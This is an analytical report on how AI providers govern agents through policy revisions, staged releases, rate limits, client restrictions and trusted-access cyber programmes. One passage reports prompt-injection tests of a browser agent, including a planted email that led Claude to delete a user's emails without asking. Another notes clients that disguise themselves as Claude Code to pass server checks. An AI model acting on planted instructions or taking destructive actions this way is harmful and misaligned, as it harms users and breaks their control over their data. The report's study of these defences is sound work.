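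The total also depends on whether one counts dated versions or edited sentences. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies from 11 companies, with 3,463 sentence-level edits between consecutive versions, or around fifty per version. Usage policies may change at a different rate, but counting sentence edits will still give a far larger total.

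A usage policy is only one of the documents that set a provider's rules. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, a volunteer-maintained collection, tracked 141 documents from 48 AI services, about three per service, until December 2025. OpenAI's consumer terms changed on 1 January 2026 and its service terms on 13 November, and neither date appears in the usage policy's changelog.

Rules can also operate for months before they reach the policy:

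- Anthropic published its guidance on agents as a help page in August 2025, and said that the page did not replace the policy. The 2026 policy itself makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools and browsers.
- The 2026 controls for machines build on a hardware standard that Anthropic had already published.
- In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. It banned "sustained and needless" cruelty toward its models only in the 2026 policy, and Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* quotes the company as saying that ending conversations will remain the main way to enforce the ban.
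- OpenAI's 2026 revision incorporates national security principles that the company had adopted earlier.

The provider began to apply or publish these rules before the dates in the table. Finding out when a rule began to affect customers also requires checking the help pages, the service terms and the product.

### Notice, and what it means for a running agent

Anthropic has given about a month's notice of each main revision: 27 days in 2024, 31 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, when it announced the changes on 8 October. OpenAI gave 30 days in 2026 and at least 26 in 2025, since its new text was online by 3 October. It seems to have given no notice when it changed its rules on military use in January 2024.

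Consumer terms have a similar notice period. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, 2026) examines the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from an EU consumer's position. All six give consumers 30 days to accept new terms or leave, according to a summary by the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the study. All six also let the provider change the service itself without notice.

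An agent that is running when new terms take effect keeps sending requests, and its owner has to make sure that its later actions comply. OpenAI keeps the old policy in force until 20 November 2026 and preserves express permissions in existing agreements, but its notice includes no general exemption for agents already running.

From 20 November, when OpenAI's clause begins to cover submissions, an immigration adviser whose agent files residence applications must have a person review each one. The adviser has to make the agent pause before it submits anything, since telling it to be careful would not be enough. The adviser must also find a reviewer and make sure that applications the agent began under the old rules are reviewed.

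An intermediary whose business needs approval has 30 days to apply, but OpenAI has not published a timetable for its answer. If OpenAI has not answered by 20 November, the intermediary must either stop offering direct access to OpenAI's models or breach the policy. If it stops offering access, its customers' agents may stop working too.

A month is probably enough time to add a review step to one agent. It is short for a company with hundreds of agents across several providers, because each provider sets its own effective date and the company must first find out which agents take high-stakes actions. OpenAI offers a form to sign up for policy updates, which is more useful than a tracker that also reports trivial changes, such as edits to the language menu.

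Providers don't have to give such warning when they change the model. Pandit found that consumer terms make users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, even though users have no control over how the model works. Anthropic's clause on agents puts a similar responsibility on businesses. If a model update makes the staffing company's agent start rejecting applicants it used to refer to a person, the company may breach the policy even though the policy hasn't changed.

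## How have agent and computer-use features been released in stages?

Providers usually release new agent features in stages, whereas a usage policy binds every customer from the same date. They open a feature to a small group, watch what happens and then let more people in, using one or more restrictions to limit access. Operator, an agent that did tasks in its own web browser, launched with three restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), users had to pay for the Pro plan and be in the United States, and Operator was only a "research preview", a label for an unfinished product.

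### The gates and what providers learn behind them

A waitlist gives the provider the most control over how many people use a feature. In August 2025 Anthropic let 1,000 subscribers to Max, its premium plan for individuals, try a browser extension now called Claude in Chrome. The extension lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms using the person's own logins. Anthropic explained in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that its own tests couldn't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice. It planned to use what it learned to improve its classifiers, its models and the extension's permission settings.

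The testers weren't typical users, though. Anthropic asked for people without safety-critical or sensitive setups and told them to start with sites they trusted. It also blocked financial sites and advised testers to avoid legal and medical ones. These precautions were sensible for the testers, but they meant Anthropic could learn little from the pilot about what happens when someone gives an agent access to their bank account.

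Many consumer launches restrict early access by paid plan. OpenAI (2026) opened ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, to Pro, Pro Lite, Enterprise and Edu users first. Anthropic started with Max subscribers when it brought Cowork, its agent for everyday work, to the web and phones in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Release Notes*, 2026), and with Max and Team subscribers when it added Cowork to Chrome's side panel that August (Anthropic, *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*). Restricting access by plan keeps the number of users down and favours those who pay most towards the computing, but it doesn't screen for careful or honest users.

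Releases staggered by country are harder to interpret. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* reported in July 2025 that Europeans would have to wait for ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, until OpenAI was ready to launch it there. European law may have contributed to the delay. But an agent that misreads a web page is no more dangerous in one country than in another, so it's unclear what a provider would learn about safety by releasing it in one first.

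API customers have account tiers instead of plans. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company cut its tiers from five to three in October 2026, and that organisations move up automatically once they have bought enough credit. Anthropic had merged its own tiers into three in June, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Most organisations moved up and none got lower limits. A tier based on purchases measures spending, so a fraudster with enough money can move up as fast as a legitimate customer. Tiers also no longer seem to restrict computer use much. Neither company named a minimum tier in its release note when Anthropic took its desktop tool out of beta in August 2026 or when OpenAI added computer use to its Agents API in September.

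The beta label is the weakest gate. In Anthropic's API, a developer typically switches on a beta feature by adding a header, a short piece of text sent with each request. The label warns customers that the feature may fail or change, and it keeps some cautious customers away. For example, Anthropic made computer use eligible for work covered by HIPAA, the US health data law, only when the tool left beta. A hospital might therefore have waited almost two years to use it, while a small startup could start immediately.

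The same ability can also be at different stages in different products. In spring 2026, Anthropic's computer-use tool was in public beta for developers, and its Chrome extension was in beta for subscribers to any paid plan. Anthropic's *Week 14* (2026) introduced computer use in the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as a research preview. Access to a few models also depends on who the customer is. For example, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview by invitation only in April 2026.

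### From first users to general access

The table shows the number of weeks from the first outside users to general access. A product reached general access when the company dropped its beta or preview label or, if it had none, opened it to the company's main paying customers.

| Feature | First access | General access | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use (API) | 22 October 2024, public beta | 19 August 2026, out of beta | 95 |
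| OpenAI's Operator | 23 January 2025, Pro subscribers in the US | 24 July 2025, Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, as ChatGPT agent | 26 |
| OpenAI's computer use (API) | 11 March 2025, separate preview model | 5 March 2026, part of GPT-5.4 | 51 |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025, Pro subscribers | 24 July 2025, Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | 1 |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 August 2025, 1,000 Max subscribers | August 2026, all paid plans, out of beta | about 50 |
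| Claude Managed Agents | 8 April 2026, beta | Still in beta on 9 October 2026 | 26 so far |
| Anthropic's browser tool (API) | 19 August 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, limited set of organisations | API customers by 29 September 2026 at the latest | under 4 |
| OpenAI's Agents API | 10 September 2026, public beta | Still in beta on 30 October 2026 | 7 so far |

Google has also staged its releases. It previewed its computer-use model in October 2025 and began opening Gemini 4 Argon in stages in September 2026.

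Developers could use the tool throughout the 95 weeks in the first row. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) offered it from the first day on the company's own API and on Amazon's and Google's clouds. The travel firm with the booking assistant could have started building that day, though the assistant would have performed poorly. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the model completed 14.9% of tasks when it worked from screenshots alone, and 22% when it was allowed more steps. Anthropic called the feature "experimental", advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks, and said it was releasing the tool early to get their feedback.

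Claude in Chrome had a real queue. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) give the stages:

- 26 August: 1,000 Max subscribers;
- 16 September: 10,000 Max subscribers;
- 29 September: everyone left on the Max waitlist;
- 24 November: all Max subscribers;
- 18 December: all paid plans.

Any paying customer could therefore install it after 16 weeks, though it stayed in beta for about eight months more.

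OpenAI launched Operator 13 weeks after Anthropic's computer-use beta. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches Operator* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to widen access, refine the agent through user feedback and eventually build it into ChatGPT. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an agent that incorporated Operator and had its own computer, which it could use to research a topic, fill in forms and make slides. Pro subscribers got access first, followed by Plus and Team subscribers over the next week. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes list access for Enterprise and Edu customers from 8 August, about three weeks after launch, consistent with the order The Decoder had reported at the start.

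OpenAI first offered developers computer use through a separate model, computer-use-preview. According to its changelog, OpenAI built the ability into GPT-5.4, its main model for professional work, a year later, and into the smaller GPT-5.4 mini 12 days after that.

OpenAI's subscribers now seem to wait less for new releases. Operator took half a year to reach subscribers outside the Pro plan, while ChatGPT agent took a week. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, it promised access to paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days". By 29 September, API customers could also use a faster version. OpenAI launched Astra with monitoring that can stop an agent's conversation for review, so the company relies partly on watching the model in use rather than on a long preview.

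But the companies had already released similar products before the later ones, so it was reasonable for them to move faster. ChatGPT agent was partly Operator under a new name, so its one-week rollout followed six months of testing on Pro subscribers. Anthropic's browser tool for developers had no beta, but it came out alongside a closely related tool that had already spent 95 weeks in beta.

For less familiar products, the gap hasn't clearly shrunk. Claude in Chrome launched after ChatGPT agent and took much longer to become generally available. Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API, which let developers run agents on the provider's infrastructure, were both still in beta in October 2026. The nine intervals are weak evidence of any trend, because they come from two companies and measure slightly different things.

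The products also changed during testing. When Anthropic expanded the Chrome pilot to 10,000 people, it let Claude keep working on long tasks after the user switched tabs. When it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, it added scheduled tasks and an option to approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without asking again. The first 1,000 testers had started with a more limited agent, so what Anthropic learned from them in August applied only partly to the agent it offered in November.

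OpenAI's Agents API changed even faster, gaining computer use after 19 days. In October, OpenAI let agents schedule their own follow-up tasks. A week later, it added an option for a model, instead of a person, to approve or deny some of an agent's requests. These changes all came within one public beta, so customers got a more autonomous product without having to meet a new access requirement.

### Did providers open the gates because the features were safe?

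Anthropic came closest to citing a safety test when it made Claude in Chrome generally available. Before the pilot, it had tested the extension against prompt injection (planted instructions like those in the hotel's web page), using 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% of the time with them. Anthropic wanted to get these figures "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available, but it didn't say how close.

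A year later, Anthropic said in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that its defences "give us the confidence" to open the extension fully. Attacks in the original evaluation no longer succeeded against its three newest models, so Anthropic replaced that evaluation with stronger attacks from professional testers. With all its safeguards running, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all involved low-severity scenarios.

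These test results are good evidence that the extension had become safer, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. They are weaker evidence that the release depended on passing a safety test, because Anthropic never published a pass mark. Outsiders therefore can't tell what score would have kept the extension in beta.

Most of the expansion in access also came earlier, when the defences were much worse. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards it had in November 2025, 16.7% of the stronger attacks succeeded. The company opened the extension to all paid plans in December 2025, and Opus 4.5 was one of the models users could choose. Anthropic may not have known the 16.7% figure at the time, since it reported the stronger test only in 2026. Claude also asked pilot users to confirm purchases and other high-risk actions, which might have stopped some of these attacks. By the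 time Anthropic announced the much better results, every paying customer had been able to use the extension for about eight months.

Anthropic took computer use out of beta in its API on the grounds that the tool worked well. *Build production agents with computer use* emphasised that Claude could now take several actions per turn, which saves time and money, and that healthcare customers could use the tool for regulated work. One customer reported that its longest insurance workflow had dropped from 32 minutes to 13. The announcement cited no safety test, although before the beta Anthropic had built classifiers to detect harmful computer use and had the American and British AI safety institutes test the new model.

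OpenAI delayed part of the ChatGPT agent rollout because of limited capacity. It had planned to give Plus and Team subscribers access at launch but postponed it because of "higher-than-expected demand", BGR reported. A week after launch, OpenAI announced that the rollout to all three plans was complete and added "Sorry about the delay!", in a post that appears in BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*. The apology suggests that the delay was not meant to protect users.

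Providers also use waitlists and previews for features that pose no obvious new danger, so a waitlist isn't by itself a sign that the provider is worried about safety. In August 2026 OpenAI offered Ultrafast mode, which makes a model answer faster, only to select customers and invited others to sign up for updates. Anthropic had a waitlist for its own fast mode. Faster answers probably require scarce hardware, which would explain why both companies limited access.

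There is slight evidence that developers release agents more cautiously than other products. OpenAI moved its Decisions API, which turns text and images into short typed answers, from beta to general availability in 16 days in October 2026, while the Agents API stayed in beta. But an agent service is much harder to build, and OpenAI was still adding major features to its own, so the longer beta may have had little to do with safety.

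### Is staging worth the delay?

Releasing a feature in stages limits the damage a problem can do, because fewer people have the feature at first. But rare problems often don't show up in small groups. If a fault affects one user in 5,000 during a stage, it has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in a pilot with 1,000 users, and about an 86% chance in one with 10,000. This is a good reason to use several stages of increasing size, as Anthropic did, rather than one small pilot followed by a launch to everyone.

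Pilots are also likely to underestimate attacks. Someone who plants instructions in web pages wants as many victims as possible, so they have little reason to write an attack for an extension that 1,000 people use. The only successful attack that Anthropic described in detail came from its own testers, before the pilot began. They sent an email, supposedly from an employer, asking for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic later listed real-world monitoring, automated attackers and outside testers as sources of the attacks it trains Claude to resist, but didn't say how many came from each, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the staged release.

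The case for staged release is clearer with ordinary bugs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in its API on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, including in computer use. It had fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 eight days after that model's release. An agent that works from screenshots may misread one and click the wrong button. Releasing each model to a small group of customers for a few days first might have exposed either bug before it affected everyone else's agents.

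The case against staging is that it limits only the harm a company's own product can do, and people who want an agent may go to whichever company offers one first. Anthropic started its Chrome pilot 40 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. Someone on Anthropic's waitlist could pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and have an agent browsing the web the same day. When Anthropic announced the pilot, it called browser agents "inevitable" and said that the agents already emerging made its safety work "especially urgent".

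It's less clear that competition has made the stages shorter, because the dates are consistent with either possibility. Anthropic kept adding users in stages for 16 weeks even though OpenAI had opened ChatGPT agent to Plus subscribers within a week. But Anthropic also increased its pilot tenfold after only three weeks, and it hasn't said whether competition affected the pace.

Anthropic's API also made the company's limit on access to the Chrome extension less effective. While only 1,000 subscribers could test the extension, developers could build browser agents with the older computer-use beta, which was less resistant to attacks in Anthropic's tests than the extension with its new defences.

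A reasonable defence of this is that a developer can run an agent on a separate machine with no personal accounts, as the travel firm does, while the extension works in a browser where the user is probably already logged in to their email. But developers also build products for the public, so a startup could have used the API to make a browser assistant and sold it to people who had never heard of prompt injection.

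A provider can also reverse a general release, which makes a long preview less necessary. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for all customers on 9 June 2026 and announced on 1 July that it had restored access, so customers must have lost it for part of the time in between. But withdrawing a model doesn't bring back emails an agent has deleted, and it interrupts the work of everyone who depends on the model. Pausing a pilot with 1,000 testers would be much less disruptive, and a company may be more willing to do it.

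## Do rate limits, prices and client restrictions limit autonomous use?

Even after a provider opens an agent feature to everyone, rate limits and prices restrict how many agents a customer can run and how fast, but they have almost no effect on what an agent decides to do. Providers also restrict which software may use a subscription, and they seem to do this mainly to control costs and protect their own products.

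### How many agents fit under a cap

According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, OpenAI can cap a customer's requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and the customer has to wait after reaching any one cap. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes separate caps per minute on requests, input tokens and output tokens. Anthropic refills the allowance continuously, so a cap of 60 requests a minute may act as a cap of one request a second.

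As an illustration, suppose the travel firm with the booking assistant has a cap of 2,000,000 tokens a minute. Each step its agent takes uses 50,000 tokens, including the resent conversation and a new screenshot. The firm can then run:

2,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 40 steps a minute

Anthropic's lowest published tier allows 2,000,000 input tokens a minute on most of its models. If each step an agent takes uses a hypothetical 50,000 input tokens, a firm on that tier can run 20 agents taking two steps a minute each. If it starts a twenty-first, some of its agents will have to wait.

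The firm could probably run many more agents than this by using caching, which it can set up in its own software without asking for a higher limit. Most of each request repeats the previous one, and the provider can store the repeated part temporarily in a cache so the model doesn't have to process it again. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache towards its usual input cap. If 80% of each request comes from the cache, a step counts as only 10,000 tokens, and the firm can run 200 steps a minute, or 100 agents. At that rate, Anthropic's separate cap on output would still allow 2,000 tokens per step.

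OpenAI also limits how quickly a customer's traffic can grow. As a rule of thumb, it advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 40 million, the highest standard cap for GPT-6 Astra, would take about two and a quarter hours. Someone who launched hundreds of agents at once would probably run into errors, which gives OpenAI a little time to notice.

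None of these caps restricts which actions a single agent may take. In the example without caching, one agent uses 5% of the firm's allowance, and it may need only one step to delete the firm's booking records.

Caps are more useful against harm that depends on volume, such as spam or trying stolen passwords on thousands of websites. But a cap of 40 steps a minute still allows 57,600 a day, which is enough for a spammer who is willing to work slowly.

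OpenAI applies its caps to organisations and projects, not to individual users. One traveller who makes heavy use of a travel firm's booking assistant could therefore use up the firm's whole allowance. OpenAI advises its customers to set their own limits for each user, and to consider offering bulk processing and automated social media posting only to people they trust, but the travel firm would have to build those controls itself.

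### What spending buys

A customer can raise most of these caps by spending more. The table shows OpenAI's paid tiers and the total credit a customer must have bought to reach each one. The last two columns are illustrative and use the price of $10 per million input tokens given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. They assume 50,000 tokens per step, two steps a minute per agent, no caching and no charge for output.

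| Tier | Credit bought | Tokens per minute (Astra) | Monthly usage limit | Agents at once | Time at full speed before the monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | 1,000,000 | $500 | 10 | 50 minutes |
| Launch | $100 | 4,000,000 | $5,000 | 40 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Grow | $500 | 40,000,000 | $200,000 | 400 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

For agents that run all day, the monthly limit is much stricter than the per-minute limit. But a customer can reach the highest tier by buying only $500 of credit. In September 2026, an earlier version of OpenAI's *Rate limits* put the price of the top tier at $1,000.

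Anthropic caps a customer's monthly API spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on its tier. A customer that reaches its cap loses API access until the first day of the next month unless it gets a higher limit. Anthropic assigns tiers according to an organisation's usage history and account standing, and may start new customers on lower limits to prevent fraud.

To reach Google's top tier, a customer must have paid $1,000 and made its first successful payment at least 30 days ago. This is a better check on a rich fraudster than a spending requirement alone, because the fraudster would still have to wait a month or find an older account.

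Google also limits how much some accounts can spend in any ten minutes "to protect against unexpected charges". The limit is $10 in the lowest paid tier. An agent stuck in an expensive loop could hit this limit before its owner noticed, which makes it one of the few caps suited to a runaway agent.

The caps have risen while agents have become more capable. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, noted that Anthropic's top tier then allowed 2 million input tokens a minute, which its lowest published tier now allows on most models. He also noted that OpenAI had just raised the GPT-5 cap in its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. Providers probably raised the caps as they added computing capacity, since one would expect caps meant mainly to contain dangerous agents to have tightened as the models improved.

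Claude Fable may be a partial exception. In its lowest published tier, Anthropic allows 500,000 input tokens a minute for Fable, a quarter of what it allows for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives no reason for the difference, and Fable may just need more hardware.

Buying a higher tier doesn't necessarily give a customer access to more powerful models. An organisation in OpenAI's Grow tier may still have to meet other requirements before it can use a particular model.

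### Flat-rate plans and agents that run all day

API prices discourage people from leaving agents running for no good reason. At Astra's prices, one agent taking two steps of 50,000 tokens every minute would cost about $1,440 a day in input alone. If 80% of each request came from the cache, it would still cost about $475 a day. A subscription removes this incentive, because the monthly fee is the same whether the agent works for ten minutes or all night.

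In July 2025 Anthropic announced that, from 28 August, its Pro and Max plans would have weekly limits in addition to the existing limits that reset every five hours. It said some subscribers were running Claude Code continuously in the background, and others were sharing accounts or reselling access. One person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

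Those few subscribers probably included many of the people who ran agents unattended. But the limits depend on how much someone uses Claude, whether or not they supervise it. A programmer who directs Claude closely for sixty hours a week could reach the limits sooner than someone whose agent does a small job unattended every night.

### Subscriptions in third-party clients

A third-party client, meaning software not made by the provider, can avoid API prices by using a person's subscription. When a subscriber signs in to Claude Code, the program receives a credential that it sends with each request. If another program uses the same credential, its requests also count against the flat-rate plan. Many people ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Claude this way.

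In early 2026 Anthropic's servers began rejecting requests from some third-party clients, with an error message that the credential was authorised only for Claude Code. On 4 April Anthropic stopped Pro and Max subscribers from using their plans' usage allowances with OpenClaw and similar tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that subscribers could still use these tools on a pay-as-you-go basis, but that some would pay up to 50 times as much.

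In the blog post *Anthropic Just Closed the Subscription Loophole* (2026), a developer complained that the change took effect within 24 hours of its announcement and that people woke up to broken automations. Anthropic usually gives a month's notice before it revises its usage policy. Here, though, it was using a technical limit to enforce a ban on automated access that was already in its consumer terms, although many subscribers had come to rely on the ban not being enforced.

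Anthropic sets out its current rules in *Legal and compliance*, part of the Claude Code documentation. It intends subscription logins for ordinary use of its own applications. Developers who build products on Claude should use API keys. They may not offer a Claude login in their own apps, collect subscribers' credentials or send users' requests through individual plans.

Anthropic's November 2026 usage policy applies its ban on unauthorised resale to anyone who routes requests through consumer subscriptions. For example, a startup might buy 50 Max subscriptions and sell access for less than the API price, sending each request through whichever account had allowance left. Anthropic would see what looked like 50 heavy users and wouldn't know who the real customers were.

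The clause also covers services that misrepresent their client. A service that tries to get past the check on Anthropic's servers by labeling its requests as coming from Claude Code would therefore also break the usage policy.

These rules still allow people to run agents unattended on a subscription. A company may host Claude Code on its servers and let users sign in with their own plans, provided it doesn't modify the program. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says subscribers can also use their plans for Claude Code commands run from a script and for agents built with the SDK. A programmer can schedule Claude Code to fix bugs at 2 a.m. every day. If they used the same login to do this work with OpenClaw, Anthropic could block them, although both agents would be running unattended.

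Anthropic's guidance isn't entirely consistent. In an update dated 15 June 2026, more than two months after the OpenClaw cut-off, it wrote that "third-party app usage" still counted against subscription limits. It may have meant only apps it permits. In the same update, Anthropic paused a planned change to how plans cover agents built with its kit. In October, it added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, which let subscribers run some agents with an API key at no extra charge until the credits run out.

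Google seems to have taken similar action against OpenClaw users. In a thread on its developer forum, *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent*, several paying customers said they had lost access without warning. One customer could still use Gemini in a browser, but objected to paying $250 a month for little more than chat. Others didn't know whether the ban was permanent. These are complaints from affected customers, so they don't show how many accounts Google restricted or why.

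### Cost, competition or safety?

One person on the Google forum asked why the company had banned people when it already had rate limits. Probably, a provider can afford a flat-rate plan only if most subscribers use much less than the maximum. For example, if a typical subscriber costs the provider $30 a month and one who always reaches the limit costs $2,000, the provider can afford a few heavy users, but not a popular agent that turns thousands of ordinary subscribers into heavy users. This fits Anthropic's explanation that its advertised limits "assume ordinary, individual usage".

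Anthropic let OpenClaw users continue if they paid for what they used. This is the best evidence that cost was the main reason for the restriction, because charging by the token doesn't make an agent any less autonomous or less capable of deleting someone's files.

Cost doesn't fully explain why Anthropic treats its own software differently. A script that runs Claude Code all night could use as much computing power as OpenClaw. Anthropic's client may use the cache more efficiently, or Anthropic may be willing to lose money on subscribers who use its own products. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors matters.

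Developers who object have a reasonable complaint in either case. Someone building a rival agent has to charge users API prices, while Anthropic can include its own agent in a flat fee. The Next Web reported that OpenClaw's creator called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He had joined OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor, two months earlier, but the price disadvantage affects independent developers too.

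Safety is the weakest explanation for the restrictions on clients. A provider knows when its own client prompts the user for permission, but can't be sure that a third-party client ever does. Yet the provider will usually accept the same third-party client if it uses an API key, so the restriction does little to reduce the risk of a client acting without permission.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cite preventing misuse or abuse as a reason for their rate limits, along with capacity or performance. But OpenAI's example is someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt it, which is mainly a danger to OpenAI and its other customers.

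### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI has restricted another company's software through a business contract. Cursor is a code editor that lets users choose models from several providers, including OpenAI. In June 2026 SpaceX, which also owns xAI, announced that it would buy Cursor's developer for $60 billion, and completed the purchase in August. Shah and Kalia of Reuters reported that the change of ownership gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel its contract.

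On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed an end date of 12 November, 76 days later, which the company said was the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* also covers OpenAI's concern about distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

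OpenAI's argument is plausible. A provider can't see much of what happens inside a large partner's product, so it has to trust the partner to keep its promises. If the new owner has broken a similar contract before, there's good reason to doubt that it will honour this one.

But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave. Its coding agent, Codex, competes with Cursor, and Cursor's new owner develops rival models. The research firm IDC concluded in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turns access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthens Codex. Both motives could be genuine, and either would lead to the same decision.

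Cursor's users can keep some access to OpenAI's models by entering their own OpenAI API key, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. The key works for chat and ordinary agent requests, but not for background agents or automations. A programmer at the keyboard could therefore still use an OpenAI model in Cursor, while an agent that starts by itself overnight would need another company's model.

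This restricts autonomous use, although OpenAI's stated concern was the contract with SpaceX. The restriction is also easy to avoid. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of the editor's model traffic, and users can switch their background agents to Claude or one of Cursor's own models. They can also run OpenAI's agent in Cursor by installing the Codex extension.

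## How do identity checks and trusted-access programmes decide who gets more capability?

Trusted-access programmes vary a model's safeguards according to who the customer is, whereas rate limits and prices work the same way for everyone who can pay. Applicants the provider has vetted get fewer refusals, or a model that other customers can't use. OpenAI and Anthropic run such programmes for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair a program or break into it.

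Suppose the travel firm learns of a serious flaw in the software behind its website. Its administrator installs the fix and asks a coding agent to check that it works. The agent has to write an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw, and run it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows responses to very similar requests at three levels of access:

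- With ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused to write the exploit and offered defensive help instead, such as a scanner.
- With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but wouldn't try the exploit on a live website.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, built a tool for attacking the live website and tried it out on a local test server.

The prompt for the live test included a web address but not the owner's name. The request contained no evidence of permission, so at the highest access level OpenAI was relying on what it knew about the customer.

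### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table shows what each tier changed in November 2026, according to OpenAI.

| Model | No Daybreak access | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
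| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red also covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A Blue customer can't get fewer refusals on Astra, though OpenAI says it is working on that.

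For the riskiest requests, almost all of the added capability comes with Red access rather than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. The test used the kind of requests Red was designed for, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

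The test also measures willingness more than skill. Another test asked agents to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, and in its standard setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than the cyber model. The general model evidently had the skill, and whether it used that skill probably depended on how the test presented the task.

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few may have Red access as an exception. An applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and switch on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with stronger ways of signing in. At least one of these must be a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the account holder is present. The applicant must meet these requirements before starting the identity check, which is run by the company Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed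 passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Passing doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

Organisations follow a different process. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, they fill in a form, pass a "Know Your Business" check by Persona and then go through OpenAI's own eligibility and suitability checks. Red customers must have staff sign in through a central company login. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from internet addresses OpenAI has approved. A company can't get access just by signing a contract or paying more.

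Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to switch it on for particular staff or a particular API project, and someone signed in to Codex through ChatGPT has to turn it on before making a request. The travel firm could therefore use Blue to test its website while its booking assistant kept the standard safeguards. The firm may not use Daybreak in the assistant or pass access on to customers. It has only promised to follow this rule, but separate project settings make the rule harder to break by accident.

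Once approved, a customer can use Daybreak for unattended work. Codex accepts the setting in commands that run without a person present, and OpenAI recommends this version of Codex for large-scale automation. OpenAI also strongly encourages, but doesn't require, a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run.

### From a pilot to Blue and Red

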